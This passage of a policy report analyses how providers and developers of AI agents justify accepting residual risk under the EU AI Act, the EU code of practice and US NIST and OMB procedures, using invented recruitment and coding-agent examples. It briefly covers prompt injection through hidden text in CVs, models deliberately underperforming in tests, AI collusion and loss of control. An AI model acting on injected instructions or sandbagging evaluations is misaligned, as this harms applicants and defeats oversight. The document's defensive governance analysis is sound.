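The feasibility reading requires the provider to adopt every technically possible design measure, whatever it costs, and only then judge the remaining risk. This fits the words "technically feasible" and the fact that the article doesn't mention cost. But the same paragraph refers to the "most appropriate" measures, and the one before it refers to an "appropriate balance" in applying the Act's requirements. These phrases would add little if every possible measure were compulsory.

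The reasonableness reading draws on negligence law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. As an example of the last factor, they point out that a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Weighing these factors can also count against a provider, because a system that does little good may be unacceptable even after its provider has done everything possible to reduce the risk.

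This reading is harder to defend because Parliament proposed almost exactly these words and the final Act lacks them. A provider could argue that lawmakers thought the words unnecessary, but a regulator could reply that they were considered and rejected.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a British safety standard that considers the burden of a precaution but gives it less weight than the risk. An English court explained the standard in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. A duty-holder may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and on some versions, the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be. Teichmann reads the final Act as applying this standard in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. On this reading, high-risk systems fall between the uses that the Act bans and those too minor to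 regulate, and a provider must keep reducing their risks until further effort would be grossly disproportionate.

Article 9 does not contain the phrase, so this is an argument about how to fill a gap in the text. Regulators may well adopt it eventually, since it gives weight to "technically feasible" without requiring a provider to spend millions on a trivial improvement.

### One risk, three verdicts

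The recruitment agent may rank people with career breaks too low. Suppose that recruiters read these applications themselves, but 120 people a year across all the employers who use the agent still miss an interview they should have had. The provider could add a second ranking model from another supplier and send every disagreement to a recruiter. It could then also build a separate model for each type of job. To compare costs with benefits, it values each lost interview at €10,000. All these figures are invented.

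| | Second ranking model | Separate model for each type of job |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €900,000 | €6 million |
| People spared per year | 60 | 30 more |
| Value of the harm avoided | €600,000 | €300,000 |
| Cost divided by value | 1.5 | 20 |
| Feasibility reading | Required | Required |
| Reasonableness reading | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP reading | Probably required | Probably not required |

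The provider could stop reducing the risk at 120 lost interviews a year under the reasonableness reading, at 60 under ALARP and at 30 under the feasibility reading. (No fixed ratio marks gross disproportion, but 1.5 is probably too low and 20 is probably high enough.) Under any of these readings, the provider must still judge the remaining risk acceptable. If 30 lost interviews a year were too many for a system of this kind, the provider could not justify them by showing that it had run out of feasible measures.

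The conclusion also depends on valuing each lost interview at €10,000. At €20,000, the second model would avoid €1.2 million of harm for €900,000, and the reasonableness reading would require it too.

### Weighing harm to other people

The provider chose the €10,000, but it loses nothing when an applicant misses an interview. The strongest reason not to let providers weigh costs against harm is that they have a commercial interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs, and the people who bear the harm take no part in the decision.

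Fraser and Bello y Villarino take the objection seriously, quoting the Commission's statement from 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". Courts have the constitutional authority to trade off one person's rights against another's interests, yet people still accuse judges of presenting their own preferences as reasonableness. A product team would make the same judgement before anyone had used the system. Giving the judgement to standards bodies doesn't help much, since their members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights.

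Another objection is that some harms shouldn't be weighed against other considerations at all. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for bias, but expects that systematic discrimination would probably count as unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. Recording a risk in a risk file is also no defence to a discrimination claim. Under EU equality law, an employer who disadvantages women through an apparently neutral practice must have a legitimate aim and use means necessary to achieve it.

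On that view, all three stopping points are suspect. But every ranking method makes errors, and recruiters working without an agent also mark people down for career breaks, so a rule against any unfair ranking would rule out every method of hiring. The provider can still separate systematic disadvantage from scattered mistakes. The register counts the 12 pairs in 400 in which the CV with a break ranked lower, and the file should also count the pairs in which it ranked higher. If there were also 12 of those, the agent would be erratic, but if there were none, it would be penalising career breaks, and the remaining risk would be much harder to call acceptable.

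Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a stricter rule wouldn't remove the value judgement, because somebody still has to decide when to stop reducing risk. This seems right, and it means the real objection is to providers making that judgement alone and in private. The provider could ask an equality body, a trade union or a group of returning parents what a lost interview is worth, and whether they would assign it a value at all.

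### Risks that nobody can list

All three readings depend on the provider knowing which risks remain. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, Faroldi (2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents. In Faroldi's view, risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of misuses, and workable estimates of each harm's likelihood and severity.

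A general agent's purpose is to do whatever its user needs, which is too broad to anchor a list of risks. Any purpose narrow enough to do so would misdescribe the product. The possible misuses are also open-ended, because the agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. A coffee machine can be misused in only a few ways, whereas a coding agent can in principle do almost anything a computer can. The agent can also change the probability of harm as it works, since each email it sends or file it edits alters the situation in which later harm might occur. Faroldi considers these failures conceptual, meaning that better data or more careful testing wouldn't fix them.

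The argument is stronger for some agents than for others. The recruitment agent has a stable purpose, because ranking applicants is what makes it high-risk. The office agent for "any task in your inbox" is a bigger problem, because if it needs a risk file, its purpose does little to determine what the file should cover.

The point about misuse is also weaker than it seems. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, and a provider can foresee a harmful result without foreseeing every way it could happen. The recruitment agent could leak an application through thousands of sequences of actions, but they all end with personal data leaving the system, so a control on outgoing data works against any of them.

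Some harms have no such exit. Faroldi's example is manipulation that emerges from a series of individually harmless actions. The recruitment agent might answer applicants with foreign names a day later than others and offer them slightly worse interview times. Each email would pass inspection on its own, and only a comparison across hundreds of applicants would reveal the pattern.

The most serious difficulty is estimating how often harm will occur. An acceptability judgement needs at least a rough estimate, but an agent that learns from its work, or faces attackers who adapt, has no stable rate of harm. For agents in a closed environment, Faroldi suggests measuring how likely the agent is to break defined rules over a whole sequence of actions, and adding up the possible violations weighted by their probability. For example, a tester could run the recruitment agent through 1,000 complete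 hiring rounds and count how often it contacted someone outside the applicant list. Faroldi accepts that this won't work for truly general agents, because nobody can sample their situations in advance.

For those, the brief proposes designing agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action, much as people do, and governing them through norms addressed to the agents themselves. Whatever its long-term merits, this doesn't help a provider complete its documentation now, because Article 9 places its duties on the provider. For the nearer term, Faroldi suggests that the EU's AI Office commission a study of whether Article 9 can work for agents already on the market.

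Companies already face a version of this problem, independently of the Act. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage, because the people who approve new systems won't authorise behaviour that they can't list or guarantee. Reid and colleagues don't say how many agents this affects, and they base their account of current practice on conversations with a selection of companies, including insurers, online marketplaces and startups. The account is still useful evidence, because these assessors were protecting their own organisations and had good reason to want the agents to work.

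### Narrower permissions and their price

The usual response is to limit the agent to actions that an assessor can list. Reid and colleagues accept that this works for some tasks and can still be very valuable. In the companies they consulted, agents that deal with the public mostly process documents or answer questions using an approved handbook. This approach makes agents less flexible, since an agent confined to a procedure can't solve problems the procedure doesn't cover. Reid and colleagues found it unclear what a highly autonomous agent could viably do in a public-facing role.

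If the recruitment agent lost its permission to send email, recruiters would have to send 1,500 emails a month themselves, which would take 100 hours at four minutes each. Those hours count as a reason to keep the permission under the reasonableness reading and, with less weight, under ALARP. They don't count under the feasibility reading, so the provider would have to rely on the agent's intended purpose to justify keeping the permission.

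Narrowing also limits the kinds of action an agent can take more than it limits the harm those actions can cause. An agent allowed only to send email can still promise a salary, insult an applicant or favour one group over another.

Reid and colleagues also mention that an organisation could approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence builds up. They add that an AI system, unlike an apprentice, can't be sanctioned or held answerable. The Act makes the apprentice model harder still, because the provider must test against its thresholds before launch. A provider could combine the ideas by launching with narrow permissions, listing in the file which permissions it may add and what evidence each requires, and repeating the acceptability judgement whenever it adds one.

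For decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a school place, narrowing seems right despite its drawbacks. If a provider can't say even roughly what its agent might do to applicants, it has no basis for judging the remaining risk acceptable under any reading. Faroldi presents this as a defect in the law, but it could equally be a reason to keep very general agents out of these decisions for now.

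### A justification for any reading

No justification can protect every decision, however well it is written. If a court adopted the feasibility reading, the provider that rejected the second ranking model because of its cost would be in breach. A good justification can still give a regulator the facts needed to apply any of the readings, and state which one the provider relied on.

For the career-break risk, the file would name the people harmed and the right affected, and give the test result with its uncertainty (12 in 400, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%). For each further measure the team considered, including removing a permission or not launching, it would record whether the measure was technically possible, what it would cost, how many people it would spare, and what the agent could no longer do. It should also list benefits to applicants separately from savings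 for employers, and compare the agent with recruiters working alone. If the provider assigned a monetary value to a lost interview, the file should show who chose the figure and whether anyone who might lose an interview was consulted.

Because the system is an agent, the justification also needs to cover what its tools could cause, the limits the software enforces, and the combinations of tools that nobody tested. A separate passage should cover the overall risk, including whether several hazards affect the same people. For example, the system may rank a woman returning from a career break too low and then also give her the wrong interview time.

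The cost figures belong in this document, even though a strict regulator could use them against the provider. Moving them to a separate file, as the medical-device manufacturers were advised to do, would leave the official reasons incomplete and look much worse if that file were discovered.

The person who accepts the risk should sign and date the justification and include the evidence available that day. Anyone who reads it after an incident will know the outcome and will tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

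## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

The provider of the recruitment agent has to justify its system's remaining risk, but it licensed the system's language model from another company. If that model is among the most capable on the market, its developer has separate duties under the AI Act. Many of the largest developers have promised to meet those duties by following a code of practice. The code goes further than Article 9 on accepting risk, because it requires a developer to write down its acceptance criteria, hold back a model that fails them, and send its reasons for proceeding to the EU's AI Office.

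### One agent, two sets of duties

An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Its interface, tools and instructions make it a system. The European Commission concludes that the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems both apply to agents.

The strictest model duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is in this category. The Commission can also designate other models, and a model's autonomy or the tools it uses can be decisive.

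The two sets of duties cover different harms. The recruitment agent's Article 9 file covers the risk that the agent ranks applicants unfairly, while the model developer's documents cover the risk that somebody uses the same model to break into a hospital's network. The code applies only to models, but under one of its recitals developers should take account of the software that others will foreseeably build around a model. A developer therefore can't assess only the bare model and leave everything about agents to its customers.

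### What a signature commits a developer to

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only those with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. They assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the chapter.

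*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Many of the 21 probably have no model that the safety chapter covers.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Scholars disagree about whether following the code creates a legal presumption of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) say it does. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for harmonised standards. This reading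 is more convincing because it follows the Act's wording. The code's objectives also state that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. A developer that follows every measure is in a strong position, but the AI Office could still find a breach.

### The framework and the listed risks

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will manage systemic risk across all its models. The framework contains the acceptance criteria and the reasons for them, the safeguards for each level of risk, and the points at which the signatory will run extra tests. It also covers who is responsible and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. For each risk with defined levels, the signatory estimates when one of its models will exceed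 the highest level any of them has reached so far.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published an example framework based mainly on the code (METR, 2025). The framework includes a section on risk acceptance and placeholders for each developer to fill in.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse.
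- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

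*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises the code's list of four risks for covering fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. The drafting involved considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that are already likely. The broader search for risks does include discrimination and privacy, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models also score job applicants lower for career breaks, so that problem would probably not count as systemic. The Article 9 file covers it for recruitment. But if a shopping agent offered worse deals to customers with foreign names, both documents might miss it, because ordinary shopping isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.

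### From tiers to a decision

Suppose the developer of the recruitment agent's model is preparing a successor that is good at writing code and operating computers. In one of the developer's cyber offence scenarios, a criminal with little technical skill gives the model a company's web address, and the model, working as an agent for several hours, breaks in and locks the company's files. The figures below are invented.

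For each of the four listed risks, the code requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The developer must always define at least one tier of danger that the model hasn't reached yet. For other risks, the developer may use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

| Tier | Result when testers remove the safeguards | What the developer requires before release |
|---|---|---|
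| 1 | Completes single steps of an attack | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Breaks into a small company's simulated network in at least 20% of attempts | Also automatic monitoring, and suspension of suspicious accounts |
| 3 | Breaks into a well-defended simulated network in at least 20% of attempts | Also cyber tools for vetted customers only, and proof that under 2% of staged misuse attempts get past the safeguards |
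| 4 | Breaks into several well-defended networks at once | No release |

The developer must then apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the test, testers who fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people find ways around. The developer in this example treats a tier as reached if the true success rate could plausibly be half the threshold, which for tier 3 is 10%.

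The new model clearly passes tier 2 and breaks into the well-defended network in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. That is below the 10% threshold for tier 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.9% to 11.5%, so the developer treats the model as tier 3. The code lets each developer decide how large the margin should be and how to calculate it. A competitor that ignored the interval and compared only the 7% with the threshold could release an identical model with tier 2 safeguards, and might well comply with the code too.

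Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, so it covers agents that work inside a company before release. If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. In this case, the developer limits the cyber tools to vetted customers and improves the monitoring. Testers then try 500 times to get the model's help with a break-in, and 3 attempts succeed. The success rate is 0.6%, and the upper bound of the confidence interval is about 1.7%, so the model meets the 2% criterion.

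The code does not determine whether 2% is low enough. The developer has to justify the figure, and a percentage alone won't do that. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean that six attempts got the model's full help. The developer must also judge the overall risk, and the same monitoring may be its main safeguard against both cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

The deadline for fixing the criteria is too loose to stop a developer from fitting them to its results. A developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The code suggests at least 20 business days, about four weeks, for most model tests, so a developer could have many of its results before it approves its criteria. The code's logging requirement is probably a better protection than the deadline. When a developer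 later changes an existing framework, it must record how and why in a log, which the AI Office receives without redactions.

### What the model report must contain

The developer reports its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the developer must still send an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk.

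Those reasons consist of a detailed justification, including the safety margin, and an account of how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the coding model, it might write that the acceptance lapses if 2% or more of staged misuse attempts succeed, if a publicly available tool doubles the model's success rate, or if anyone opens the cyber tools to unvetted customers. Stating these conditions is the most useful requirement for other teams to copy, because it ties the review trigger in a risk register to the points at which the justification fails.

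The report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, a comparison that Singapore's ARC framework lacks. The developer describes how it ran each relevant test, gives the results, and explains the limits of its safeguards. It attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the developer drew five of the 200 break-in attempts at random, there would be about a 69% chance that none had succeeded. Five samples can therefore show a regulator what a test involved, but they can't confirm the 7% success rate. The developer must add any other runs that matter for understanding the risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

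The code also requires independent external testing unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer has made a genuine search and found no qualified evaluator. If it has found none, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what makes an evaluator qualified and independent.

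The code doesn't require the report to name the person who accepted the risk. A framework or report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required under the developer's own procedures. A developer could therefore describe a committee process accurately and still leave the AI Office unsure who had the authority to stop the release.

The company that sells the recruitment agent has no right to this report, but it receives other technical documentation under the transparency chapter. The developer publishes a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details.

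### What reopens the decision

A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The code's examples include a listed condition coming true, a material change in what the model can do, and new ways of building it into other systems. Evidence that the original tests were misleading also counts, and so does a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved another company's similar model.

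These triggers suit agents better than the Act's test of substantial modification because they expressly include additional tools and more computing power while the model runs. If the developer gives the coding model a tool that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, and this materially changes the model's abilities, the developer must repeat the full assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

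Under an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, a developer can avoid some duties, including external testing, if it shows that a model is no more dangerous than an earlier reference model. A model released before the code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison relies partly on quick capability benchmarks. A model's scores on these may not change when its developer connects it to a payment service, so the developer has to notice that the new tool creates a new scenario.

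A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

### The provisions on agents

In explaining how the Act deals with agents, the European Commission cites four parts of the chapter. Two list possible sources of risk, one describes a safeguard, and one covers testing.

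Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that a developer must consider when looking for systemic risks. The Commission singles out operating autonomously and planning over a long period. The list also includes using tools and operating a computer, which matter at least as much for an agent. The developer of the coding model would ask how long the model can pursue an attack without help and whether it can recover when a step fails.

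The Commission selects access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems from Appendix 1.3.3. The same model can be much more dangerous if it has an internet connection, if nobody reviews its work for six hours, or if 50 copies divide an attack between them. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the code's lists closely match the problems of agents, citing models that learn as they go and collusion between AI systems. But these entries are only things for a developer to consider. They don't cap the number of steps an agent may take or specify which actions need a person's approval.

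Appendix 3.2 sets firmer requirements. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and resources of the attackers in the scenario. They must also test the model as customers are likely to use it, with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, call tools and keep notes). If customers will run the coding model for six hours with a command line, the developer can't rely on written questions about hacking. The tests must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

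The requirement is weakest where the developer knows little about its customers. It covers integrations that the developer plans or considers, and those it knows of for similar models. That would probably include a coding agent, but might not include a small firm's recruitment agent that sends email and reads CVs from strangers. The firm still has to test that combination itself.

Measure 5.1, point 7, lists techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols, and tools for monitoring incidents. An identifier might let the recruitment agent detect that it is negotiating with an applicant's agent instead of the applicant. These techniques are only examples of safeguards, so a developer can comply without them if its other safeguards are appropriate and withstand attack.

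### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A developer may organise them to suit its structure, but it is presumed to have done enough if it follows the arrangement below, as appropriate to its risks. Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the code's model arrangement |
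|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and checking how the process works | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run those activities |
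| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Separating ownership from monitoring is the most important part. The head of research wants to release the coding model, so someone with a different job has to check whether 14 successes in 200 met the criteria. None of the four positions in the table explicitly includes the authority to accept a risk, so a developer could fill them all and still have no rule for resolving a disagreement between the head of research and the chief risk officer.

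The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how developers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect, and draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries.

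The study focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the requirement most in need of clarification. It sets out priorities for this requirement and for those on resources and risk culture, and provides a detailed checklist for the division of responsibilities. Developers must also describe the division in their frameworks, so the AI Office can compare the description with the checklist.

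Resources include staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who can't get enough computing time to repeat a test can't do much monitoring. The code's indicators for culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

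The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. The Commission promised that during that year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

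Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report, describes the AI Office's powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures including withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

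The unit that will use these powers had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They also wanted faster hiring and better pay, as at Britain's AI Security Institute. If 5 to 15 developers each send a report every six months for one leading model, the AI Office will receive roughly 10 to 30 scheduled updates a year, plus reports on new models. A team of 36 could read them all carefully, but it would struggle to repeat many of the tests.

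So far, the Commission is known to have used its milder powers, for example by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

In the example, the developer chose the tiers, the margin and the 2% limit, ran most of the tests, and wrote the report. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on developers' own criteria. What counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing are choices as well as technical findings. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them.

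Martino Lena also writes that developers don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. That is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify their criteria, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. The objection is stronger when applied to public disclosure, since the public may see only a summary.

Uuk reports that The Future Society and other civil society groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, supports part of this concern. It finds that developers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ,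 and that regulators have limited insight into how developers respond to worrying results.

The main argument against fixed thresholds is that they would be premature. The code doesn't say this directly, but one recital acknowledges that finding the best methods for making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". A regulator that set the limit at success in 20% of simulated break-ins might discover within months that the simulation was too easy, or that a new tool had tripled every model's score. Developers might also train models to do well on the official test.

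The Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations illustrates the danger of using a fixed number. In a July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that it might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and consider thresholds based on capabilities.

This is a good argument against writing a number into law, but a weaker one against setting any common limit. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. The code makes each developer decide separately, and a developer that loses customers by being cautious has a reason to choose a higher limit next time. The code offers some protection by defining "state of the art" as going beyond what developers currently accept as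 best practice. This partly answers Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry that large companies' habits would become the legal standard.

The AI Office could begin by standardising the measurements. If every developer had to report success rates on the same simulated network, with the same tools, time limit and confidence level, the Office could see which was accepting the most risk. The results would also give the Office some evidence for setting a common limit. It could update the test every six months, along with the model reports.

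## United States: official sign-off and state disclosure laws

Before a US federal agency runs an information system, including an AI agent, a senior official must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and sign that decision. By contrast, a developer can follow the EU code of practice without revealing who accepted the risk of releasing its model. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on the largest AI developers and require them to publish how they manage risk.

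### Authorisation to operate

Agencies call the official's permission an authorisation to operate. NIST describes how to obtain one in Special Publication 800-37, its guide to managing security and privacy risk. The team responsible for a system chooses its controls, assessors test them, and the system's owner sends the results to an authorising official, who approves or refuses. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorising official. According to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces the relevant NIST control, authorising officials either oversee the system's budget or answer for the work it supports. They can therefore pay for a fix, but they may also be eager to have the system running.

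If a federal agency licensed the recruitment agent to screen applicants for government jobs, the official would receive a package like this one and add the decision in the last row. The entries here are invented.

| Document | Entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Two pages on what the agent does and its main risks |
| Security and privacy plans | A filter for hidden instructions, a field-copying model, and a separate session for each CV |
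| Assessment reports | 20 of 500 hostile CVs got past both the filter and the field-copying model; no leaks in 500 attacks |
| Plan of action and milestones | Two engineers replace the free-text field that the ranking model reads with fixed choices by 31 March |
| Decision | The agent may operate until 30 September, with no new tools |

The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses that the agency intends to fix, with the tasks, resources and dates for each. If the official accepts a weakness instead, NIST doesn't require an entry in the plan, although the weakness stays in the assessment report and the agency keeps monitoring it. Someone who reads only the plan may therefore miss the accepted weaknesses. An agency would do better to list these separately, with the reasons for accepting them.

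When a team fixes a weakness, NIST's rule is that assessors add the retest result to their report without changing the original result. Later readers can then see that the first version of the control failed, which is useful if somebody proposes going back to it.

The authorising official can ask a representative to help analyse the risk, but can't delegate the decision to accept it. Before deciding, the official must consult whoever oversees risk across the agency, because a weakness in one system may expose others. NIST sets no numerical limit and leaves the acceptable level to each organisation's tolerance for risk. The official weighs the risk against the agency's need for the system and sets conditions and an end date for the authorisation.

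An agency with a mature monitoring programme can replace the end date with regular reviews, in which the official decides again whether the risk is acceptable. This suits agents better than a fixed term of several years, provided that the monitoring detects the changes that matter. NIST warns that changes made by outside providers can be hard to detect. The contract should therefore require the vendor to notify the agency before replacing the recruitment agent's model.

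### A separate signature for high-impact AI

An authorisation to operate covers security and privacy, but not risks such as the agent ranking people with career breaks too low. Agencies handle such risks under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025.

OMB calls a use of AI high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like jobs and credit. OMB presumes that screening applicants for federal jobs is high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by arguing that recruiters read every application and barely use the AI's ranking. Human oversight alone doesn't take a system out of the category. The accounts agent from earlier sections probably wouldn't be high-impact, but it would still need an authorisation to operate.

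Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must complete an impact assessment that covers at least:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the plans for reducing them
- the schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications
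- costs and expected savings
- the comments of a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
- risk acceptance, with the signature of the person accepting the risk.

The memorandum requires a signature, and it requires the agency to show the reviewer's comments to the person who signs. But the signatory doesn't have to answer those comments, give reasons, or state how much risk remains. If the reviewer wrote that 400 matched pairs were too few to detect discrimination against smaller groups, the official could read the comment and sign without recording why it didn't matter.

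OMB keeps this acceptance separate from the authorisation to operate, so the recruitment agent may need signatures from two people. The chief information officer would accept the risk that it leaks applicants' details, and an official in human resources would accept the risk of unfair rankings. Hidden text that raises its author's ranking is both a security failure and unfair to the other applicants, so each official could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with it. A shared register with a column for each signatory would show if neither had.

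The two procedures also differ in who accepts the risk. NIST calls for a senior official to do so, while OMB tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the results of the work.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can exempt a small, short pilot, or waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver annually and can't delegate the decision. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the assessments themselves, so an applicant whom the agent ranked badly may never learn who accepted that risk.

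### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls from which agencies choose. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST began work on AI overlays in 2025 and plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents working together. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the two almost identically, except that the agents in a group also coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov reports that one example in the concept paper is an office assistant that creates calendar entries.

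NIST has not yet published an agent overlay, even in draft. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) In the January outline, NIST (2026) put agents in the last of five planned volumes and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

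The overlays will be optional, and NIST invites organisations to use whichever suggestions apply to them. The overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a team that adopted every control could still have an agent that discriminates.

The predictive-AI outline already contains one control that names agents, AC-06, or least privilege. NIST applies it to people and to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving automated services their own identities and restricting their accounts to specific data. For the recruitment agent, it could work like this:

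| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden text in a CV causes the agent to email out other applicants' details |
| Control | AC-06, least privilege |
| How the agency applies it | The agent gets its own login, which can open only one application in each session |
| Test | Assessors attack the agent 500 times, then use its login to try to open a second application |
| Unfixed weakness | The agent shares the recruiters' calendar account, which shows other applicants' names |
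| Deadline | A separate calendar account by 31 March |
| Acceptance | The chief information officer accepts the exposed names until then |

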